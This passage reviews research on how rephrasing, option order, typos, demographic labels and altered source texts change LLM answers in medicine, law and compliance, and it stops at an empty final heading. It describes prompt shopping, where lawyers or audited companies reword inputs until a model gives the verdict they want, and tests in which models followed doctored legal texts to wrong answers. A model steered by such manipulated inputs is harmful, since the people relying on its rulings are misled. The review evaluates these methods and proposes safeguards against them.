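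Gourabathina and colleagues found that accuracy fell just as much without conversation as with it, which doesn't support their conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. The effect did vary by task, with accuracy falling on diagnosis but staying level on triage.

The losses are also surprisingly uniform, with capital letters, typos and a swapped gender each lowering scores by 5 to 9 points in every format. In the first version of JudgeSense, nearly identical results across judges were a sign of a faulty test. Something common to all the perturbed runs here, such as how GPT-4 extracted the diagnoses, might likewise explain part of the drop.

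All these results come from models of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation. A small model wrote four of the nine perturbations and read all the replies to the patient messages, although the team checked its work by hand. The team had doctors' answers for only 80% of OncQA and 60% of r/AskaDocs, or roughly 137 messages. A rise of 4 percentage points in reduced-care errors therefore means about five or six more patients per run.

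### A follow-up finds too much care

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, found errors in the other direction. It tested GPT-4o and four open models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,954 cases, changing gender and tone but not typing. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and the changes often made this worse. Unnecessary visits and tests waste money and staff time but are usually less dangerous than missed care.

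Newer models may not explain the reversal, because the test also changed. This time the models had to answer the three triage questions with yes or no, whereas in 2025 they wrote free text. The tone changes were also milder, adding at most one or two words such as "really" to a sentence.

In the study's headline result, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points under colourful language. That overstates the effect, because the team changed the tone only of patients' messages but compared the result with accuracy on all cases, including exam questions. The team acknowledges the mismatch in an appendix. Doctors' accuracy on tests and referrals also fell in this comparison, from 92.1% to 84.5%, which suggests that the patients' messages were harder to begin with.

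A better comparison matches each perturbed case with its own original, and keeps only cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over the gender and tone changes, accuracy then fell by these amounts:

| Model | Loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 14.2 |

Two open models of similar size to MedGemma lost about ten times as much. But MedGemma was the least accurate of the five before any perturbation, so a buyer who chose it for its stability would get more wrong answers overall.

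### Option order in exam questions

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test, because reordering the options can't change which one is right. Some of the largest effects in the medical literature come from these tests, but the most striking figures are doubtful.

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested the small 4B version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. It reports that the model changed its answer 59.1% of the time when the options were reordered. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3% when the options were shuffled randomly, and to 20.2% when every option shifted by one place.

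Random guessing would score 25%, so 20.2% is suspiciously low. In another experiment in the same paper, the same model averaged 45.1% across four orderings of 1,000 MedMCQA questions, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. That average would be impossible if reordering lowered accuracy by 20 points or more. The program may have marked the shuffled answers against the unshuffled key. Some of the sensitivity is real, since in one printed example the model chose option B both before and after the correct artery moved from B to A. But the 59% figure shouldn't be used until someone has checked the scoring.

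*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) shuffled the answer options for 200 questions from each of three medical tests and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US licensing exam, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 32.0%, and the model picked the same answer in both orders only 28.5% of the time, barely above chance. A similar doubt applies to this result. The model may have memorised the letters of published answers, but an error in matching the shuffled letters to the options would look much the same. By comparison, a table of earlier work in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) lists a drop of only about 2.8% for GPT-4 when the options moved.

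Option order barely changes newer models' answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) gave four models the same 100 MedQA questions with the answer options in their original order and in shuffled order.

| Model | Correct, original order | Correct, shuffled | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 92 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 98 | 0 | 4 |
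| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 95 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 96 | 1 | 1 |

On 300 questions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.7 points. The effect on exam questions has shrunk, partly because models now answer more of them correctly. A model's answer to a question can change between orderings only if at least one of its answers is wrong, so a model that averages 96% accuracy across four orderings can change its answer on at most 16% of the questions.

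*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which covers models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol, found that more accurate models flipped less even when accuracy was too low for this limit to matter. The correlation was −0.88, so the limit isn't the whole explanation. Option order should therefore matter most on questions that are hard for a model, and MedQA no longer has many of those. This fits the earlier finding that shuffling the options made GPT-5 get ten fewer questions right when the images it needed were missing, but caused no net loss when they were there.

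Stable answers aren't necessarily safe. When Afrasyab deleted the correct option and added "None of the other answers is correct", the four models still chose one of the wrong options on 6% to 18% of questions.

### Permutation voting

A developer can reduce the effect of option order by asking the same question several times with the options in different places. Sadanandan and Behzadan call this permutation voting and used four orderings:

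1. Write the question with the options in four different orders.
2. Send each version to the model separately, at temperature zero.
3. Convert each letter back into the option it stood for.
4. Take the option with the most votes, and record the share of votes that agree.

One of their questions asks which drug treats acute gout, and the answer is colchicine. With invented replies, the vote could go like this:

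| Options A to D | Reply | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Allopurinol, colchicine, probenecid, febuxostat | B | Colchicine |
| Colchicine, probenecid, febuxostat, allopurinol | A | Colchicine |
| Probenecid, febuxostat, allopurinol, colchicine | D | Colchicine |
| Febuxostat, allopurinol, colchicine, probenecid | A | Febuxostat |

Colchicine wins three votes to one. Each drug appears once in each position, so a model that always answered A would give each drug one vote, and its preference for A would cancel out.

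Voting scored 49.0%, about 4 points above the 45.1% average for the four single orderings, and took four times as much computation. The gain over normal use may be smaller, because the same model scored 47.6% on the full set of questions in their original order.

Voting can also help across different wordings. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asked each question in five styles and scored the most common answer. On MedQA, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini averaged 41.2% across the styles, but its most common answer was right 48.0% of the time. For Llama 3.2, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 49.0%. Voting did no better than Phi-3 Mini's best single style, so a developer who knew that style in advance would gain nothing from voting.

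Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that a clinic could also use the level of agreement between votes to decide when the model should abstain. The votes agreed 70% of the time on average. A split vote is a reasonable warning that the answer depends on something superficial, but a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. In Hariprasad's test, Google's Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of 200 MedQA questions.

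### Prompt style in small models

Hariprasad chose five models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that could run on an ordinary computer in a clinic without a reliable internet connection. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three medical tests. The prompts came in five styles: the original wording, a formal version, a simplified version, a bare question, and an instruction to answer as a practising physician.

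Phi-3 Mini gave the same answer in all five styles on 19.5% of the MedQA questions, compared with 35.0% for Llama 3.2 and 63.5% for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 was the most consistent but least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions, answering 40.0% of questions correctly.

Telling the model to act as a physician lowered MedQA scores most for Phi-3 Mini, which scored 26.5% with that prompt and 48.0% with the bare question. Hariprasad concludes that this style harms every model, but Llama 3.2 had its best score on another test, PubMedQA, when told to act as a physician. Replies also had a limit of ten tokens, so a model that began in character might have run out of room before answering, which the program would have counted as a failure.

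Instructions to reason step by step lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9% in Sadanandan and Behzadan's test, with 750 answers changing from right to wrong and 512 from wrong to right. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from a similar scoring problem. The program cut off replies after 256 tokens and recorded the first valid letter it found. In one example, the reply went through the options starting with "A) Tuberculosis", which it described as unlikely, and the program recorded A because the reply ended before reaching a conclusion.

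### Treatment plans and risk scores

Diagnoses seem to change less with wording than decisions about what to do next. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tested three open models on six invented emergencies, such as pneumonia turning into sepsis. Each case had three stages, and at each stage the model gave probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions. Harada repeated this with a neutral prompt and 20 variants that changed features such as politeness, urgency and length.

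Harada measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they diverge. For every model, the probabilities of the actions changed more than those of the diagnoses. By the last stage, the preferred action differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons.

It is hard to tell from those percentages how much harm the changes would cause. A patient with sepsis may need antibiotics, fluids and intensive care all at once, so it may not matter if the model changes which one it puts first. Some variants also told the model to take more or less risk, which is arguably a different question from whether irrelevant wording affects its answers. The models' first choices also didn't always match their own probabilities. At the last stage, Gemma 3's stated first choice had the highest probability only about 39% of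 the time.

Adding trivial facts can also change a score. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate the risk that each of 50 invented psychiatric patients would need to go to hospital. They started with 15 relevant facts and added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour and favourite season, five at a time. They also framed the request in four ways and ran every combination five times.

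The risk scores changed most when the first five facts were added. This is weak evidence of an effect, because Panda and colleagues measured the absolute difference from the starting score, which chance alone would make larger than zero. A difference that kept growing as more facts were added would be better evidence. By the study's own strict threshold for significance, this happened in eight of the 16 combinations of model and framing: all four for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3, one for Claude and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

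Some of the added facts were relevant, such as exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might reasonably consider. The models' explanations of their scores also gave weight to facts that are harder to defend. One explanation listed picking up litter as a healthy lifestyle choice that lowered the patient's risk. Such explanations may not reflect what changed the score.

### Typing errors in other health tasks

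Typos often do little damage to average performance. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older type of language model trained on medical text. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of tweets, sort medical abstracts by disease and answer questions about a patient's notes. The team added typos, deleted words or replaced words with similar-sounding ones, such as "deed" for "did".

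Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 combinations, and fell by more than half in 15. Deleting words did the most harm, which is unsurprising because it removes information. The results are good evidence that typos don't always confuse a model, but weaker evidence about individual patients, since the figures are averages.

Alkaeed's own experiment adds little evidence. It used 100 MedMCQA questions and models such as GPT-3.5 and BioBERT. Rearranging sentences lowered the share of valid responses from 98–99% to 93–95%. Most of the other measures scored text similarity, which Alkaeed acknowledges can miss a negation that reverses the medical meaning.

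### Which studies measured chance?

Only the 2025 study of patient messages subtracted the variation that appears when the same prompt is repeated. Several of the other studies ran each prompt more than once, but used the repeats for something else.

| Study | Form of the answer | Runs per prompt | Repeat baseline subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025 | Free text | 3 | Yes |
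| Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026 | Yes or no | 3, majority taken | No |
| Panda and colleagues | Risk score | 5, averaged | No |
| Harada | Probabilities | 3 | No |
| Hariprasad | Exam option | 1, temperature zero | No |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Exam option | 1, temperature zero | No |
| Afrasyab | Exam option | 1 | No |

The omission matters least for Hariprasad, who ran the models at temperature zero on a local computer, where other users' requests couldn't affect the answers. It matters more for Harada, whose models ran at a temperature of 0.2.

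### Free-text advice from the newest models

There is little evidence on how wording affects free-text advice from recent models. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) comes closest to testing this. Its main test used messages written by Claude Opus 4.6. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead, the chatbots' average accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, which could be chance, and their scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated (0.957). Individual answers may still have changed between right and wrong, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

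The wrong answers again mostly recommended too much care. In a version of the test that asked for a one-sentence recommendation, 39.6% of the answers were too urgent and 1.4% were not urgent enough. If newer chatbots generally err this way, a flipped answer is less likely to send a very sick patient home than it was in 2025.

The problem may persist, since heavy typos and emotional wording still lowered GPT-5's scores in the tests described earlier. None of the 2026 studies repeated the white-space and typo tests on patients' messages with models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The rise of about 4 points in reduced-care errors may therefore be out of date, but no comparable figure exists for current models.

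## How far does phrasing move legal and compliance answers?

Many legal disputes depend on what a word means to an ordinary speaker. US judges give this "ordinary meaning" great weight when they read statutes and contracts, and they look for it in dictionaries, surveys, large collections of text and their own sense of the language. Chief Justice John Roberts once said during oral argument that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. A language model could be a cheap substitute for such a poll, but only if its answer depends on the disputed word and not on how the court phrases the question.

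Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words in two cases in 2024. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* involved a contractor who was insured for "landscaping" and had installed an in-ground trampoline on which a girl was later injured. Newsom asked the chatbots, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" In *United States v. Deleon* he asked the same about "physically restrained", because the case turned on whether the phrase covers threatening someone with a gun. He reasoned that models learn from text of every kind, from Hemingway novels to gossip magazines, and can therefore predict how people ordinarily use words. In the second case he proposed a more modest role for them, as an aid alongside dictionaries.

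### One insurance claim, nine phrasings

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested Newsom's reasoning on 138 short disputes based on real insurance policies. In one, a car accident damages a driver's GPS unit, and the question is whether the unit is a car "accessory". Earlier research had collected answers to these disputes from 1,338 people. The team put each dispute to 15 models in nine phrasings:

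- a plain question about whether the person is covered, ending in "yes or no?" or "no or yes?" (two phrasings)
- a question about whether the person is *not* covered (one)
- a question about whether the model agrees or disagrees with the statement that the person is covered, or is not covered (four)
- a choice between options A and B, in either order (two)

All nine answers agreed in 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. When the statement that models were asked to agree with changed from "John is covered" to "John is not covered", the share of disputes that Llama 3.1 70B judged to be covered shifted by 44 percentage points. The share shifted by 46 points for Llama 3.3 70B, a version tuned to follow instructions, so its decision must have flipped in at least 63 of the 138 disputes.

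Random word choice can't explain flips of this size, because Purushothama and colleagues read each model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" directly. Hua and colleagues blamed a similar scoring method for much of the sensitivity in earlier studies, but Purushothama's team compared its method by hand with the models' written answers and judged it more reliable.

The phrasings themselves are a bigger worry. If someone asks "Is John not covered, yes or no?", the answer "no" can mean that he isn't covered or that the suggestion is wrong. "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" is hard for people too, as the team acknowledges. Three of the phrasings with "disagree" or "not", and one of the multiple-choice versions, produced 67% of the answers that went against a model's own majority. A model that mishandles double negatives has a real defect, but it may still interpret "landscaping" consistently.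 Even without those four phrasings, the remaining five produced a unanimous answer in only 33% of cases.

GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, did better than the average suggests. In 120 of the 138 disputes, only one or two of its nine answers differed from the rest, and the double negative changed its probabilities substantially. But based on the published counts, two phrasings picked at random would give opposite answers in about 31% of the disputes.

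Most of the other models were small or had received little training beyond predicting text. The team chose them because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text that models learn from. Three of them gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain question. The results are good evidence against his argument but much weaker evidence about current products. GPT-4 itself dates from 2023. In a 2026 follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rephrasing when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still matched people's poorly.

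### Should a failed stability test disqualify a model?

Purushothama and colleagues say that a model should not be used for ordinary-meaning analysis unless its answers are stable across phrasings and agree with those of ordinary people. GPT-4 with the plain question came closest to people's answers. After the team used the human answers to adjust the cut-off between yes and no, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Some of its misses were large. In one dispute, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Only 17% of people thought her insurance for escaping water from an "internal source" covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

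Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, found a similar rate of agreement and drew a more favourable conclusion. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases, about as often as the judges who decided those cases using dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation. The two studies differ mainly in the standard they apply. Purushothama and colleagues object to a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time without warning, while Martínez asks whether it is worse than the tools judges already use.

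The 1,338 people saw only one phrasing of the question, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answers if asked whether they disagreed that John was not covered. A poll of ordinary speakers might also fail a stability test that disqualifies models without comparing them with people.

### Two thousand paraphrases

In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) defend using models to interpret contracts, which they first proposed in 2024. Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar and one of their main critics, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from their earlier work. He concluded that models' legal judgments are highly sensitive to phrasing, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer.

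Choi published how widely the answers spread, but not how often the verdict flipped. Arbel and Hoffman estimated the flips for GPT-4.1 from the published figures. Of the five disputes, at most 1.8% of paraphrases changed the verdict in one and at most 3.0% in another. The estimate was 2–9% in a third, and 28–52% and 31–47% in the other two. These estimates come from the people whose proposal Choi criticized, but they are more useful than a single average because they suggest that sensitivity depends heavily on the dispute.

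The flip rate also depended on the method used to extract the verdict. For one dispute, Arbel and Hoffman calculate that at least 28% of the paraphrases flipped the verdict when it came from the probability of the first word, but at most 3.5% did when it came from the model's stated confidence. Some of Choi's paraphrases also changed the wording substantially, as Purushothama and colleagues point out, so a few flips may reflect a change in the facts.

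Arbel and Hoffman also argue that people vary more than models do. They note that a typical person's answer in Choi's survey was 21 to 23 points away from the average human answer, while GPT-4.1's was 19.7 points away. This doesn't answer Choi's objection, because the survey measured how much people disagree with each other, not whether a paraphrase changes one reader's mind.

### Prompt shopping

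A litigant who wants a particular answer can keep rewording the question until the model gives it, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping". In 133 of the 138 disputes they tested, GPT-4 gave each of the two possible answers to at least one of the nine phrasings, so either side could nearly always have found a phrasing that supported it. A judge might be suspicious of a double negative, but subtler edits can also change the answer. The team cites earlier research in which small changes to Newsom's two questions produced the opposite answers.

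Even a low flip rate is a problem if lawyers can shop for prompts. In the most stable of Choi's five disputes, up to 36 of the 2,000 paraphrases may have changed the verdict. A judge who writes one sincere question has less than a 2% chance of using one of those phrasings, but a lawyer can have a program try all 2,000 and show the court only the one that most helps the client.

Arbel and Hoffman don't want models to replace judges. They propose that lawyers submit a model's output as evidence, under rules that would limit shopping:

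1. The party disclosing the output names the model and its version, and reveals the prompt, the settings and any tools that the model could use.
2. The other side runs its own query, with a different prompt or model if it likes.
3. The judge can order further tests of how much the answer depends on the prompt, or appoint a neutral expert.
4. Courts punish anyone who fabricates or manipulates an output.

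Disclosing the winning prompt doesn't reveal how many others the lawyer tried and dropped. Letting the opponent query the model is a better check, though it may leave the judge with two contradictory answers, each from a carefully chosen prompt. Of the proposals, a "Choice of Model" clause deals most directly with shopping. The parties write the model and the form of the question into the contract, so they commit to a phrasing before they know what the dispute will be. Arbel and Hoffman expect such parties to run the draft contract through the model before signing, so some of the shopping would move from the question to the contract's wording. They also suggest that a clause without a version number should cover later versions of the model, which may answer differently from the one the parties tested.

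### The same question twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measures how much models' answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, which gives a baseline for studying wording effects but no evidence of them. It uses 500 cases that US federal appeals courts decided by two votes to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. Three models then received each summary 20 times, at temperature zero, and had to say which party should win.

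Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differs from the others. This gives a higher figure than comparing two runs. Two runs picked at random disagree 10% of the time if the answers split 19 to 1, and 53% of the time if they split 10 to 10. The last column of the table uses these two extremes to calculate the possible range.

| Model | Unstable questions | Chance that two runs disagree, over all questions |
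|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1–6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5–27% |

GPT-4o and Gemini often gave nearly unanimous answers to the unstable questions, so the true figures are probably in the lower part of each range. All three models date from 2024. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, but its temperature was fixed at 1.

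These flips may not be very worrying if both answers are legally defensible. Three experienced judges had read the full record of each case and still disagreed, and o1 had instructions to make both sides' arguments equally strong. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. In a free speech case, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on business was broader than necessary, and the model weighed that differently from run to run.

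But much of the instability depends on the model, not just on how close the case is. If closeness alone made cases unstable, mostly the same cases should have been unstable for all three models. The correlations between the models' stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18, though 24 cases were unstable for all three, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance.

Choosing between defensible answers by chance can also be unfair. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention that Virginia's supreme court removed a judge who had settled a hard custody case by tossing a coin. Either parent might have been a reasonable choice, so the objection is purely about fairness. It applies much more to a model that decides a case than to one that helps a lawyer list the arguments. The 43% rate is not an estimate for routine legal work, because the study excluded every case on which the judges agreed.

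### Contracts with a known answer

Disputes over what a contract means rarely have a known correct answer, so Arbel and Hoffman created one by hiding a clause that the parties to a real contract had negotiated. Laypeople, lawyers and six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were given the rest of the contract and a short account of a dispute, and chose what the missing clause said from four options. Across three contracts, laypeople were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and the models 88%. On 119 further contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026, the same six models averaged 87%.

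This is good evidence that recent models can extract a lot from a contract, but only indirect evidence about phrasing, because a model can score 88% and still change some answers when the wording changes. In a more direct test, reported in a footnote, three models had to decide who should win a dispute for 145 newly filed contracts. They were asked both whether party A should prevail and whether party B should, and the two answers were consistent about 85% of the time.

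Arbel and Hoffman say the answers "rarely changed", but 15% of the 145 contracts is about 22, and opposing lawyers would naturally choose these two forms of the question. Some of the inconsistency may be chance, since there was no baseline from repeating the same question, and some may come from a tendency to say yes to whatever the question proposes. The 15% rate is still one of the few figures on legal phrasing for models released in 2026, and it is far lower than the rates for most of the older models in the insurance test.

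The models' steadiness also led to errors when a contract departed from usual practice. They were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual legal or commercial practice, but only 59.8% of the time when it reversed that practice. In a follow-up question about a contract for bottles, 81 of 84 runs chose the same wrong price, apparently because another part of the contract stated it prominently. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the three original contracts to favour the other party, which changed the right answers, accuracy fell from 88% to 60%. They call the models "excessively obstinate" here. A model that relies on what contracts usually say will pass many tests of rewording but miss the unusual term that the parties fought over.

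### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked whether models apply rules for the right reasons. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man with a well-trained guide dog violates only the text of the rule, while a man with a naughty monkey violates only its purpose. People and models rated how far they agreed that each man "broke the rule".

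The study, first posted in 2025, now covers 13 models. In one experiment, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 received four versions of the general instructions and a seven-point scale that ran in either direction. Changing the instructions and reversing the scale both affected the ratings, but the rule's text and purpose still drove them under every version. The models' average ratings also correlated strongly with people's (median 0.91, minimum 0.78). Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models have a general ability to apply rules, which changes in wording disrupt but do not eliminate.

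That conclusion is reasonable for averages, and it helps correct the idea that sensitivity to wording proves a lack of understanding. It doesn't show that individual decisions are stable. If a new instruction lowered every rating by one point, the correlation with people's ratings would not change, but every case just above the line between "broken" and "not broken" would get the opposite answer.

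In another of their experiments, the models did have to answer yes or no. The researchers told them either that they had only 4 seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds first. People rely more on a rule's text when they have to wait, but for a model that answers with a single token, neither instruction changes the time available. The instructions didn't change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. In cases that broke only the rule's text, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a breach 54% of the time when told to hurry and 70% of the time when told to reflect. The instructions also affected all four newer models, in different ways. One explanation is that the affected models were imitating a person under time pressure. That may suit a psychology experiment, but it would be a fault in a tool that checks for breaches.

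Some legally irrelevant facts have less effect. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment on a war crimes appeal in which the defendant was portrayed as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which should not affect the outcome. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were not affected by the portrayal, unlike those of the professional judges in the original experiment. A later version of the study, *Judge AI* (2026), reports that GPT mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations.

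### When the cited law is wrong

Lawyers usually give a model documents to work from, and errors in those documents can do more damage than any rewording of the question. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, such as by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered without documents, with the correct texts, and with texts the team had altered to point towards a wrong answer, for example by changing a date or the scope of an exception. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

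| Model | No documents | Correct texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

The models that gained most from correct texts also lost most from false ones. The two larger models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they were following the altered texts to the wrong answers. Molfetta and colleagues see this as a particular weakness in law. Their figures only partly support this, because four of the seven models, including Llama, did even worse with altered texts on medical questions.

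A changed date is a relevant feature. The prompt let the models discount a text that seemed misleading, but a lawyer given a convincing forgery of a regulation, with no way to look up the original, might also get the answer wrong. The experiment supports requiring reliable sources, but it doesn't support the argument from irrelevant features.

The team also tested the format of general legal exam questions, which does bear on that argument. Four of the changes kept both the question and the correct option. They included replacing the option letters with Roman numerals, removing the labels and always putting the correct answer last. Gemini's average accuracy moved by between −4.2 and +1.2 points, and GPT-OSS 120B's by between −6.3 and +3.0. These effects are modest, though the averages don't show answers that flipped in opposite directions, and the models ran at a temperature of 1. When the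 team removed the question altogether, Gemini still picked the right option 65% of the time, which is a more awkward result for anyone who buys a legal tool because of its exam scores.

### Compliance checks

A compliance check determines whether a set of facts breaks a rule. For example, it may assess whether an annual report makes the disclosures an accounting standard requires, whether a series of bank transfers is money laundering, or whether an employee's message breaches company policy. There is very little evidence on how phrasing affects these checks, and no well-established net flip rate for any of the three.

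The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. The restaurant example has the same structure as a policy check, and deciding whether an EU act is still in force is part of actual compliance work. Policy tools also sort text into named categories, and in one of the tests of LLM judges, replacing the category names with neutral codes noticeably changed how the text was sorted. These results give a bank or an auditor reason to test its own tool, but they can't show how much phrasing would change that tool's answers.

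Many compliance questions are easier than an appeal that divides the judges, because a required disclosure is either in the report or missing. If rephrasing mostly changes answers in close cases, as Choi's five disputes suggest, it should change fewer answers to these questions. Any changes will be harder to excuse, because only one answer is right.

The party being inspected often writes the text that the model reads. A company with access to the same model as its auditor could rephrase a weak disclosure in its annual report until the model accepted it. This is a form of prompt shopping, and keeping the auditor's question secret would not fully prevent it.

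Overall flip rates can be especially misleading for money-laundering alerts if few of the alerts are genuine. Suppose 200 of a bank's 10,000 alerts deserve a report to the authorities, and a change in how analysts phrase their notes leads the model to dismiss 40 of those 200 but changes no other decisions. The flip rate is only 0.4%, but the bank now misses a fifth of the alerts it should report. A random sample of 500 alerts would contain about ten genuine ones, too few to detect the problem reliably, so a useful test needs a large set of confirmed cases.

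## How far do names and demographic labels move decisions?

Unlike a typo or the order of the options, a name or race label identifies or describes the person the decision is about. If changing the name or label changes the answer, the model may be discriminating as well as unreliable. Researchers test for this with a paired audit, in which they submit the same case twice and change only one feature. Economists have long tested employers this way, by sending them matching résumés under different names.

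The changed feature can be a stated label, such as the line "Race: Black", or a proxy that only suggests the characteristic, such as a name, a postcode or a university. A label gives the cleaner test, because the model can't misread it and nothing else about the case changes. But few lenders would put an applicant's race into a prompt, so a gap found this way may never appear in a real product. Names do appear in real prompts, but a name can also suggest age, class or religion. Similarly, two postcodes can differ in house prices as well as in who lives there.

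The test questions need checking too. One common set has 70 scenarios in which "yes" is supposed to be good for the person concerned, but *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two in which it isn't. One asks whether to suspend someone's account permanently, so a model that answered "yes" more often for Black account holders would appear to favour them. In another faulty scenario, the gender label describes a therapist and the race label describes the patient.

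### Dental X-rays

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each X-ray came with the same description of a 42-year-old with private insurance and three weeks of discomfort in the back teeth. Only the race and sex fields changed. Five race or ethnicity labels and two sexes made ten versions, and two controls either marked both fields "Not stated" or left them out. The models returned a diagnosis, a treatment plan and several ratings.

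On average, the labels had little effect. The largest shift on any rating scale was in Claude's prognosis, which was 0.055 of a step worse on a five-step scale for Black patients than for White patients. GPT-5.4 recommended treatment that was 0.052 of a step more invasive for Hispanic patients than for White patients. Individual answers changed far more than the averages did. The table gives the percentage of answers that differed from those in the "Not stated" control.

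| Answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.2 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| Treatment plan | 4.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Invasiveness of treatment (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| Prognosis (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Confidence (0 to 100) | 5.0 | 45.6 | 9.7 |

The averages compare one group with another, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. The percentages in the table compare any label, including "White", with "Not stated". Claude changed its diagnosis for 12.0% of the patients labelled White, its lowest rate, and 15.5% of those labelled Hispanic, its highest. The differences between groups could be chance, so the 14.1% figure is not evidence that Claude treated the groups differently.

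Some of the changes are probably noise. The team sent each prompt once, at temperature zero, so it has no measure of how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. All ten labelled versions of an X-ray are also compared with the same control answer, so one fluke in that answer could count as ten changes.

Comparing the two controls gives a rough substitute for a baseline. Removing the unfilled fields changed GPT-5.4's rating of invasiveness on 78 X-rays, about 11%, and its confidence on just over half. Filling the fields with a race and a sex changed these ratings less often. The same was true of Gemini's ratings of invasiveness, prognosis and confidence. For these two models, chance or the layout of the form could explain most of the changed ratings.

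The average shifts are harder to put down to chance, and they are less trivial than they sound. Because the models rate in whole steps, an average shift of 0.055 steps means that for every 100 X-rays, Claude gave about five or six more patients a prognosis one step worse when they were labelled Black than when they were labelled White.

Saravi and colleagues did not test whether the recommendations were correct, but their figures give reason to doubt that they were. Gemini and GPT-5.4 each named an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis in about 84–85% of the controls, although the experts who annotated the X-rays had marked one in only 36%. Claude did so in 2.6%, so a clinic's choice of vendor would have affected far more diagnoses than the patient's race.

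### Newer models with a repeat baseline

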